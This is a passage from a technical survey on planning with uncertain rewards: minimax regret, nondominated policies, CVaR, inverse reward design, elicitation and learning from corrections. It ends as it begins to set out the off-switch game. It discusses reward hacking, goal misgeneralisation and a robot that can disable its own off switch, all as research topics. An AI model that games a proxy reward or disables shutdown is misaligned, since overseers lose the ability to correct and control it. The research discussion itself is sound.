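The adversary's rival policy is always optimal under the reward the adversary picks. Regan and Boutilier (2010) use this fact in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* to avoid the mixed-integer programme. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward. Xu proves that, when the set of feasible rewards is convex, any other policy does worse than some single alternative under every feasible reward.

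Given a list of the nondominated policies, the subproblem can be solved as a series of small linear programmes, one for each policy on the list. Each programme finds the reward that gives its policy the greatest advantage over the current one. In tests with 3 to 7 states, this was roughly ten times faster than the mixed-integer version.

Building the list is the slow part. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with the best policy for an arbitrary feasible reward. For each policy on the list, it tests the effect of taking a different action in one state and then returning to the policy. It uses a linear programme to search for a feasible reward under which this change does better than every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such change does better under any feasible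 reward.

The list can be very long, since an environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, deterministic policies. The list's length depends mainly on how many independent numbers determine the reward. The table gives averages for environments with 64 states.

| Unknown numbers in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
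| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. The method therefore suits large environments with simple rewards, such as weighted sums of a few known features.

### Working with an incomplete list

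A partial list of rival policies can be good enough. Suppose that, under every feasible reward, some policy on the list comes within ε of the optimal value. The minimax regret computed from the list is then at most ε too low. Regan and Boutilier prove that the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. It is also within ε, because the computed minimax regret is no higher than the true one, and the policy's largest regret against all rivals exceeds the computed figure by at most ε.

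The footpath is worth 0.65 × (1 − y), so when the river is worth nothing, the footpath is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.4. If the list contains only the river and waiting, ε is therefore 0.25. The computation then returns the mixture that takes the river 60% of the time, with an apparent largest regret of 0.24. Its true largest regret is 0.49, which taking the river only 35% of the time would have reduced to 0.39.

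In random environments with 256 states and six unknown numbers in the reward, 500 policies brought the average error in the minimax regret below 2%. Building that list took under two hours, but each later regret calculation took less than half a second. But πWitness does not calculate ε, so a user without the exact answer would not know how good the list was.

Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* provides the missing bound. Its algorithm divides the feasible set into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, the list's shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm finds the best policy for the reward at each corner and adds to the list the one that corrects the largest shortfall. This gives a bound on ε at every step. After 500 policies, ε had fallen to less than 1% of its initial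 value, and after 2,000 to nearly 0.1%.

They also update the list as people answer questions about the reward. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so some policies are no longer optimal under any remaining candidate. Deleting those policies makes room for others without slowing the calculation.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The environment had 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 unknown numbers in the reward. To keep each regret calculation under a second, they could list fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list, the upper bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting level after 40 answers, because the error from using an incomplete list remained. When they spent ten seconds updating the list after each question, the bound reached zero after about 60 answers.

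### Later methods

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to build the list of nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal in a flat-sided region of reward space. The algorithm calculates the region's sides, then picks a reward on the other side of each one and computes an optimal policy for it. It reaches every region because the regions are all connected. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, since it never compares a new candidate with the whole list.

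An approximate version follows random straight lines through the feasible set. In environments with 64 states, four unknown numbers in the reward and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it reduced the error to 5% in 26 seconds and below 1% in 33 seconds. πWitness took 243 seconds to reach 5% and did not get below 1% in 20 minutes.

The 2009 method remains useful when the set of feasible rewards is not convex. This can happen when a person says only which action is best in one state, because the answer depends on what the person would do afterwards. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, handle this by fixing the binary variable for that state and action at 1 in the mixed-integer programme.

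Minimising worst-case regret is harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain. If they are known and the policy may randomise, the problem is easy for a short list of candidate rewards. But *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that finding a single policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard even when the user has an explicit list of possible environments. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar hardness result when the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* handles uncertainty in both rewards and transitions by sampling possible models, which is faster but not exact.

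### Minimax regret with neural networks

None of these methods is practical for a reward with millions of parameters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks to reduce worst-case regret, but varied the training environment and kept the reward fixed.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. An agent that always goes to that corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

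Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A policy of always going to the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that maximises average return may never correct it. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the same policy could lose up to 1. Regret-based training adds an adversary that searches for mazes where the agent's return falls furthest below that of the best possible policy. The adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

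Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret over all mazes is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of optimal for any later mix of those mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them and the smallest worst-case regret is zero. When the reward is ambiguous, the agent cannot see which candidate reward is true. The smallest worst-case regret for the closed road is therefore 0.24, and more training cannot reduce it without further information about the river.

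In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly generated mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find a minimax-regret policy. These results suggest that networks can learn from an approximate search for the worst case, at least in small simulated worlds.

It is much weaker evidence that the same approach would work over a feasible set of rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in the mazes where the intended and unintended goals conflict, so training supplies the information that the original mazes lacked. If the reward had been learned from behaviour in mazes with the cheese in the corner, it might have rewarded reaching the corner. Training on mazes with high regret under that reward would then have made the agent pursue the wrong goal more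 reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the case where the true goal is uncertain in these rare situations to future work.

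## Planning with an average or risk-weighted reward

Minimax regret is hard to compute because the worst-case reward changes with the policy. Giving each candidate reward a weight and maximising the average return avoids this difficulty and leaves one ordinary planning problem, however many candidates there are.

### Planning with the mean reward

Return is linear in the reward. For two candidates r₁ and r₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, and a policy with occupancy measure d,

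w₁(r₁·d) + w₂(r₂·d) = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)·d.

The policy with the highest average return is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that this remains true in a new environment, and when the policy must keep some cost within a budget.

The policy that maximizes the mean reward may not be optimal under any candidate reward. Suppose a host doesn't know whether a guest eats only fish or only meat. The right dish is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and pasta is worth 6 either way. Fish and meat each average 5, so the host serves pasta, a sensible hedge even though it is second best in both cases. This can happen because the average of the two candidates is not itself a candidate. When the feasible set is convex, as it is for a fully recorded optimal policy, it contains the mean reward, so the chosen policy is optimal under at least one candidate.

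Averaging also discards the spread of the candidate rewards. A river that is certainly worth 0.5 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, so the planner treats them alike.

### Equal weights are not neutral

With the courier's road closed, the choice between waiting and taking the river depends on which of several weightings is used, and each could seem neutral. Weighting all feasible pairs of values equally gives the river an average of 1/3, which favours waiting, while weighting all river values equally gives it 1/2, which favours the river. The first average is lower because a low river value is compatible with more road values than a high one. A user could also weight all road values equally, and then all river values below each of them, which gives the river an average of 1/4.

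The same problem arises in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a prior (weights chosen before seeing any behaviour) and updates it on the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir proposed the approach in 2007 and suggested a uniform prior over a hypercube, with each reward drawn independently between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can favour some demonstrated policies over others.

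In one of their examples, a very patient worker lives in a village with one job and can move permanently to a town with two. A policy specifies whether to move and which job to take in the town, so there are four deterministic policies. Staying is optimal only if the village job pays more than both town jobs, which has probability 1/3 when all three pay rates are independent and uniform. The two policies that stay split this probability and get 1/6 each, while the two that move get 1/3 each.

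Someone who believes that the pay rates are independent should accept this result, since the better of two jobs probably pays more than a single job. Lazzati and Metelli object that the user was supposed to have no such knowledge. They replace the hypercube, which limits the rewards themselves, with a set that limits the optimal values of states and the penalties for worse actions. A uniform prior over this set makes every deterministic policy equally likely. For noisy behaviour, similar sets give equal volume to all policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability.

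Treating policies equally is also a convention, and it doesn't carry over to a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which their prior treats policies equally in the original environment but is biased toward some of them in the new one.

### Reward centroids

The mean of the feasible rewards under such a prior is called the centroid. For the new priors it has a simple formula, which follows from the recipe for feasible rewards: choose a value V(s) for each state and a penalty for each action not taken. The prior is symmetric in the values, so they average to zero and drop out. The penalties all have the same average. After rescaling, this leaves:

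| Model of behaviour | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if not; 1 / (number of actions) in unvisited states |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | ln π(a \| s) − ln of the highest action probability in s |

The formulas for noisy behaviour assume that the expert visits every state. None of the three formulas uses the transition probabilities, so the user can estimate all three from demonstrations alone. For an exactly optimal expert, the estimate is exact once the user has seen every state the expert visits. If the expert visits 10 states and reaches the rarest in 10% of trajectories, 53 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to see all 10 with 95% confidence.

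The centroid adds little information to the demonstrations. If an optimal courier takes the road when the river and waiting are also available, the centroid assigns 1 to the road and 0 to the other two, so it can't be used to choose between them once the road closes. A noisy courier who takes the river more often than waiting would reveal which of the two is better.

In sequential problems, planning with the centroid can mean copying the expert. If the expert has visited every state, repeating the expert's action earns the highest possible reward at every step, in any environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for the optimal and Boltzmann models, although in the Boltzmann case the planner repeats the expert's most frequent action. In a maze where a wall has moved, such a planner would keep pushing against the wall. Fu and colleagues had already found that the maximum-causal-entropy formula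 could fail in new environments.

Lazzati and Metelli simulated planning with centroids on a 10 × 10 grid. The new environment reversed the direction of every movement action and sometimes blocked some cells. They compared the centroid policy with one whose occupancy measure was as close as possible to the expert's. The two behaved similarly, repeating the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, but the centroid policy treated all those states as equally important. When an obstacle separated the maximum-causal-entropy version of the centroid policy from some of those states, it went to nearer ones at a discount factor of 0.9 and went around the obstacle at 0.99. Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour with little relation to the expert's.

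These simulations measure behaviour, not returns under a true reward, so they can't show that replaying the expert's actions is a good idea. The noisy versions returned to visited states partly because the algorithms gave every action elsewhere the lowest possible reward, a choice that the centroid theorems do not cover.

### Averaging only the bad cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst share of the candidates, and the user chooses how large that share is. Suppose the river is equally likely to be worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, and waiting is worth 0.4 in every case.

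| Share of candidates averaged | River | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% | 0.10 | Wait |
| Worst 40% | 0.20 | Wait |
| Worst 60% | 0.33 | Wait |
| Worst 80% | 0.45 | River |
| All | 0.54 | River |

The top row is the maximin rule and the bottom row is the plain average. Some authors average the highest costs rather than the lowest rewards, as *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

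An older measure, value at risk, is the return that a policy reaches in at least a given share of cases. The river is worth at least 0.6 in 60% of cases, and that would still be true if its two lowest values fell to −10. CVaR would register the fall. It is also much easier to optimise, because for a worst share p it equals

the maximum over σ of [σ − (1/p) × the average of max(0, σ − return)].

For the worst 40%, the maximum is reached at σ = 0.6. The river falls short of 0.6 by 0.5 under one candidate and by 0.3 under another, so its average shortfall over all five candidates is 0.16. The maximum is therefore 0.6 − 0.16/0.4 = 0.2, which matches the table.

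Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used this formula to plan with a sample of rewards from a Bayesian posterior. They maximise

b × (average return) + (1 − b) × CVaR,

where the user sets b between 0 and 1. With one extra variable for the shortfall under each sampled reward, the whole problem becomes a single linear programme over occupancy measures. For the five river values and the worst 40%, the river scores 0.54b + 0.2(1 − b), which exceeds 0.4 when b is above about 0.59.

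CVaR applied to returns has the same weakness as maximin, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change the choice. Brown and colleagues give a version that cancels such constants by first subtracting the demonstrator's return under each candidate. This version requires a demonstrator whose behaviour is still a meaningful baseline in the target environment, and there is no such demonstrator in the closed-road case.

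### What the blend does in practice

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 1%. Maximising the average meant never replacing parts, while maximising CVaR meant always replacing them at the last stage and sometimes at the two before it. Intermediate values of b gave up a little average return for a much better result in the bad cases.

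The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, all drawn from an assumed prior. A cautious policy depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, which often has the least evidence behind it.

In another test, one demonstration crossed a grid to an exit while staying on white cells. This suggested that red cells were worse, but not by how much. The policy that maximised average reward took a shortcut through the red cells. The policy that maximised the CVaR of the return still crossed one, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the detour was longer. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether. Both versions of their method did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an older maximin method, whose policies were both partly random. But Brown and colleagues scored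 all the policies on the same posterior that their method had optimised, so the result depends on the posterior being right.

The linear programme handles thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Computing the posterior is often slower, since it usually involves solving a planning problem repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the blend to policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a posterior inferred from preferences. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to compute posteriors for larger problems.

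*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies a related idea to models that score the steps of a process one at a time. It keeps an ensemble of reward hypotheses, weights each by how reliable it appears on labelled data, and then shifts the weights conservatively to counter overestimated rewards. The labels can show that one hypothesis is better than another, whereas the courier's past choices cannot distinguish between hypotheses about the river's value.

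### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that an engineer writes down is also ambiguous. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

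They propose to treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one, made in a particular training environment. The probability that an engineer with true reward r* writes the reward r' is proportional to

exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that r' produces in the training environment),

where β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. If the training environment has no lava, every possible lava penalty produces the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the posterior for the lava penalty is simply the prior.

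The exact posterior requires a lot of computation. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The reward for lava stays ambiguous because the demonstrations never visit lava, which is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

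Averaging would not protect the robot. If lava is as likely to be worth 5 as −5, its mean is 0, and a shortcut across it looks harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They tried choosing the worst reward once for the whole trajectory and choosing it separately at each step. The second method can combine penalties from different candidates, so it is more cautious than any single reward justifies. It still worked better, because a limited sample may not contain a single reward that penalizes every dangerous terrain.

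### Choosing a reference point

Like maximin, this kind of planning depends on where each candidate's zero lies. Setting one option to 0 under every candidate fixes the zeros but favours that option. Suppose a bridge scores 2 more than a ferry under one candidate and 1 less under another. The cautious choice is then whichever of the two is set to 0. In any choice between two options, the one set to 0 is chosen unless the other is better under every candidate.

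Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. With the value of the starting state fixed, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. With the value of the average training terrain fixed, it looks for routes like those it would have taken in training. The third option measures each trajectory against all the others available under the same reward. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

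In the experiments, 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot entered it much less often than one that optimised the written reward directly. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about new cells, the cautious robot went to a target that both identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It did about as well as before when the engineer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. When the reward depended on a classifier's prediction of the terrain, every method did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

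This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

### Rewards that correlate with the written one

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also plan for the worst case, but they replace the posterior with the single assumption that the true reward has correlation ρ with the written reward over the states and actions a reference policy visits. The reference policy can be the one already in use. Every reward with that correlation is a candidate. All candidates are given the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which provides the common zero and unit that maximin needs.

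The worst case then has a formula. Rescale the written reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let P be the new policy's average written reward on this scale. Let D be the sum, over all states and actions, of (d − d_ref)²/d_ref, which measures how far the new occupancy measure d is from the reference policy's. The new policy's true return per step then improves on the reference policy's by at least

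ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − P²),

in standard deviations of the true reward.

Suppose the reference policy uses three routes equally often, and their written rewards on this scale are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Always taking the top route gives P = 1.22 and D = 2. If ρ is 0.8, the true improvement is at least 0.56. If ρ is 0.4, the bound is −0.16, so the switch could lower the true reward. The bound is positive only when ρ is above 0.5.

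In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy without solving for the worst reward. This is expected, since their method optimises worst-case return. Their policies also had higher average returns, and less variable ones, over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. The user still has to supply ρ, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward.

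The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation does not limit the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy has never crossed lava or picked up gold, the formula gives no reason to do either.

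## Asking for the information that would change the decision

A robot that has never encountered lava can avoid it out of caution, or it can ask someone whether lava is bad. Asking takes people's time, and most rewards have too many unknown entries to ask about each one, but many of them don't affect the decision. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, argue for choosing questions by their effect on the quality of the decision. A question is worth asking only if at least one of its possible answers would lead to a better choice, either immediately or after a follow-up question.

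### A useful question and a nearly useless one

With the courier's road closed, the river could be worth anything from 0 to 1, waiting is worth 0.4, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.24. Asking whether the river is worth more than 0.4 settles the choice. The user takes the river if the answer is yes and waits if it is no. The regret is zero either way, although the river's exact value is still unknown.

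Asking about the road is much less useful, because its value no longer affects the return of any policy. The answer helps only because the courier's earlier choices show that the river is worth no more than the road, so the road's value puts an upper limit on the river's. Learning that the road is worth 0.9 lowers the smallest worst-case regret only from 0.24 to 0.22. The answer settles the choice only if the road is worth 0.4 or less.

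A user who is willing to assign probabilities can also calculate how much a question is worth. If every river value is equally likely, taking the river without asking returns 0.5 on average. Asking first whether it is worth more than 0.4 raises the average to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the question is worth asking if doing so uses up less than 0.08 of the return. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide when an AI assistant should ask for clarification, and subtracts the burden of both asking and answering. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also be valuable because it authorises the agent to do something.

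### Letting regret choose the questions

Regan and Boutilier use their minimax-regret solver to choose questions about a reward. They start with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action, then ask questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint between the bounds. Either answer halves the interval. After each answer they recompute the policy, and they stop when its largest regret falls below a tolerance.

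People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but they can choose between an outcome and a gamble instead. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If someone ranks gambles by expected value and prefers the river to a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, they value the river at more than 0.4.

Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. The **largest-gap rule** picks the reward with the widest interval. For one-off choices such as which car to rent, Boutilier and colleagues prove that this rule always works eventually, because the total width of the intervals limits the regret. For example, if 50 unknown values start out equally uncertain, 350 questions reduce that limit to less than 1% of its starting value.

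The **current-solution rule** multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often the current policy, or the rival that gives it its largest regret, visits that state and action. It then selects the reward with the largest product to ask about. If neither policy ever collects a reward, learning about it cannot change the difference between their returns. The regret against this rival falls if the answer raises the lowest possible value of a reward the current policy collects, or lowers the highest possible value of a reward the rival collects.

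In the courier example, the largest-gap rule might ask about the road first, since both intervals have the same width. The current-solution rule would ask only about the river. Asking at midpoints can still waste questions. If the river is worth 0.41, it takes five questions (at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.40625) to show that the river is better than waiting. A user who tolerates a regret of 0.05 could stop after three.

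Regan and Boutilier tested both rules in 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution rule, the largest regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the intervals still had 68% of their original total length. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest were needed only to prove it. The rule asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few of them. The largest-gap rule gave a much more precise reward, shrinking the intervals to 16% of their original length, but regret fell more slowly, so the user had to wait longer for a good policy.

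The savings were larger in the two-server model, which has 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the pairs. Regan and Boutilier used the relaxed solver, which can underestimate the largest regret, but the loss under the simulated true reward also fell almost to zero. When they used maximin to choose the policies and questions, the questions covered 68% of the pairs and the results were worse.

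The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. Real people make mistakes, and the method would not detect them, because it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. A mistake close to the decision threshold does little harm. For example, someone who values the river at 0.41 but says it is worth less than 0.4 loses only 0.01. Misunderstanding the question could do more harm. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of what it leads to. A commuter asked how much they like being at the station might instead answer how much they value getting to the office.

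Later work applies the same principle to other kinds of information. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops questions for rewards that are sums of separate parts. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) chooses which states to label with rewards on a fixed budget, and judges the choice by how well the resulting policy performs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests demonstrations from the starting states expected to reveal the most about how much reward the learner's current actions lose.

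### Learning from corrections

An agent can also act and let a person correct it, instead of asking questions in advance. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that faces a sequence of tasks for the same person. The reward in each task has a known part, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's reward would be more than ε below the best possible, the person demonstrates the best policy; otherwise the person does nothing.

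Suppose an agent sends the courier's parcels, and the river is truly worth 0.1. The agent knows only that the river's value is between 0 and 1, so it plans with the midpoint, 0.5. On the first day waiting is worth 0.4, and the agent takes the river and loses 0.3. The person corrects it, and the agent discards the upper half of the interval, which moves the midpoint to 0.25. If waiting is always worth 0.4, the agent now waits every day and never makes another mistake, but it never learns whether the river is worth 0.1 or 0.3. If the value of waiting changes from day to day, the agent may make more mistakes, but each one halves the interval. With ε = 0.05, it can make at most four.

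The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in d dimensions, one for each unknown reward value) that contains the true reward, and plans with the reward at the ellipsoid's centre. It makes a mistake when its policy is more than ε worse than the person's under the true reward. Its policy is still at least as good as the person's under the central reward, so the true reward must lie on a particular side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the half on the other side and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

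Each correction multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))), which is a reduction of about 5% when d = 9. The volume cannot shrink forever, because every reward the agent discards differs from the true one by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. Comparing the initial volume with the smallest possible one shows that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

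2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

This bound doesn't depend on how many tasks there are or who chooses them, but it can be large. With d = 9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 860 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst-case number of mistakes is at least proportional to d × log(1/ε). An adversary can keep presenting choices that depend on whether one reward value is above or below the middle of its remaining range, so the agent is wrong about half the time.

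The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. An agent could perform well for years and then fail badly at its first unfamiliar task. The person must also notice every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues reply that a loss the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake, but this is unconvincing when harm takes a long time to appear.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn the reward itself, and much faster. Amin and colleagues describe an environment where the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state worth 0. The agent can change the known part of the reward to test whether the unknown part is above or below any chosen value, and a single demonstration does this for every state. Seven demonstrations are enough to determine every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. Unlike the earlier method of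 comparing two environments, this works with an exactly optimal demonstrator, but the person must be willing to perform artificial tasks.

People are more likely to show a single trajectory than a whole policy. In this version, the person points out a bad action and demonstrates what to do from that state onwards, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach it. The agent averages over a batch of corrections before each cut, so the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

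Closely related work limits the total loss rather than the number of serious mistakes. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trainee doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one a senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs d attributes of each treatment but never explains how. If the vectors of weights and attributes have length at most 1, the paper's algorithm keeps the total loss below 13√d, however many patients there are. With 100 attributes, at most 1,300 recommendations can lose more than 0.1 each. No method can guarantee a total loss below √d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) had already achieved a bound proportional to √d, but with a much larger constant and no proof that the algorithm runs in a reasonable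 time. Sakaue's result also allows an endless series of ever smaller mistakes.

These methods depend on the quality of the corrections. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that a suboptimal correction can make the learner discard the true preferences. Gupta and colleagues show that a correction need only be at least as good as the recommendation it replaces.

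### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Imperfect behaviour can also narrow the set of possible rewards if we know how imperfect it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose losses have known upper limits. Suppose an optimal courier takes the road and a second courier takes the river, which we know loses at most 0.1. The road is then between 0 and 0.1 better than the river.

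This removes 81% of the triangle of feasible rewards, but it doesn't help once the road closes. The river could still be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the smallest worst-case regret is still 0.24. It does make the question about the road more useful, because if the road turns out to be worth at least 0.5, the river must be worth at least 0.4 and the user should take the river.

When the optimal expert avoids an action, a second expert generally limits how bad that action can be. The limit is tightest when the second expert takes the action often and loses little overall. A second expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if its loss could be as large as the reward scale allows. Poiani and colleagues also prove that learning from experts who take some actions only rarely can require much more data.

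Kim and colleagues remove the need for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on its regret under the true reward, and a reward is feasible only if every demonstrator's regret under it is within that demonstrator's limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the feasible set, and it shrinks the set exactly when some remaining reward would give the new demonstrator a regret above its limit.

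Kim and colleagues then bound the gap, which is the most the truly best policy could lose under any reward that remains feasible. The gap is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and their declared levels are low. A second guarantee requires only that the demonstrators cover enough different mistakes. Suppose that under some reward the best policy loses more than δ, and a demonstrator with declared level ε is at least ε − δ worse than the best policy. The demonstrator then loses more than δ + (ε − δ) = ε, which rules the reward out. If, for every such reward, at least one demonstrator rules it out this way, the gap is at most δ, even if all the demonstrators are poor.

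They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method fits all the demonstrations together, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible-set method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

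These numbers measure how good the best policy looks under the learned reward, not how well a planner would do using that reward. A constant reward would score a perfect 0 but give the planner no guidance. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

They also ran a small test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The trained model had to score a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the feasible-set method because it also received an example of bad behaviour,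 with a placeholder for every tool. The test measured only how the model scored answers, without training another model on those scores.

All of these results depend on the declared levels. A level that is too high means the demonstrator provides little information, and one that is too low may exclude the true reward. The data may not reveal such an error, because a constant reward satisfies every limit, so the feasible set is never empty. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and gradually lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data, which requires an independent way to measure performance.

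It may be easier to ask someone which of two demonstrators is better and by at least how much. Kim and colleagues show that such answers add linear constraints on the reward, and that any answer with a margin above zero rules out a constant reward.

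## Deferring to a human when candidate rewards disagree

An agent that is unsure of the reward can also let a human decide. When the courier's road is closed, the agent can propose the river and let a person approve or reject the plan. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent gains by deferring like this. Their example is a robot that can disable its own off switch, but the calculation applies to any decision an agent can refer to someone else.

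### The off-switch game

A robot is designed to maximise a person's reward but doesn't know what that reward is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot can act at once, which returns E[U], the average of U over its beliefs. It can switch itself off, which returns 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. If the person permits the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, waiting has an average return of E[max(U, 0)].

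The larger of U and 0 is never less than either of them, so

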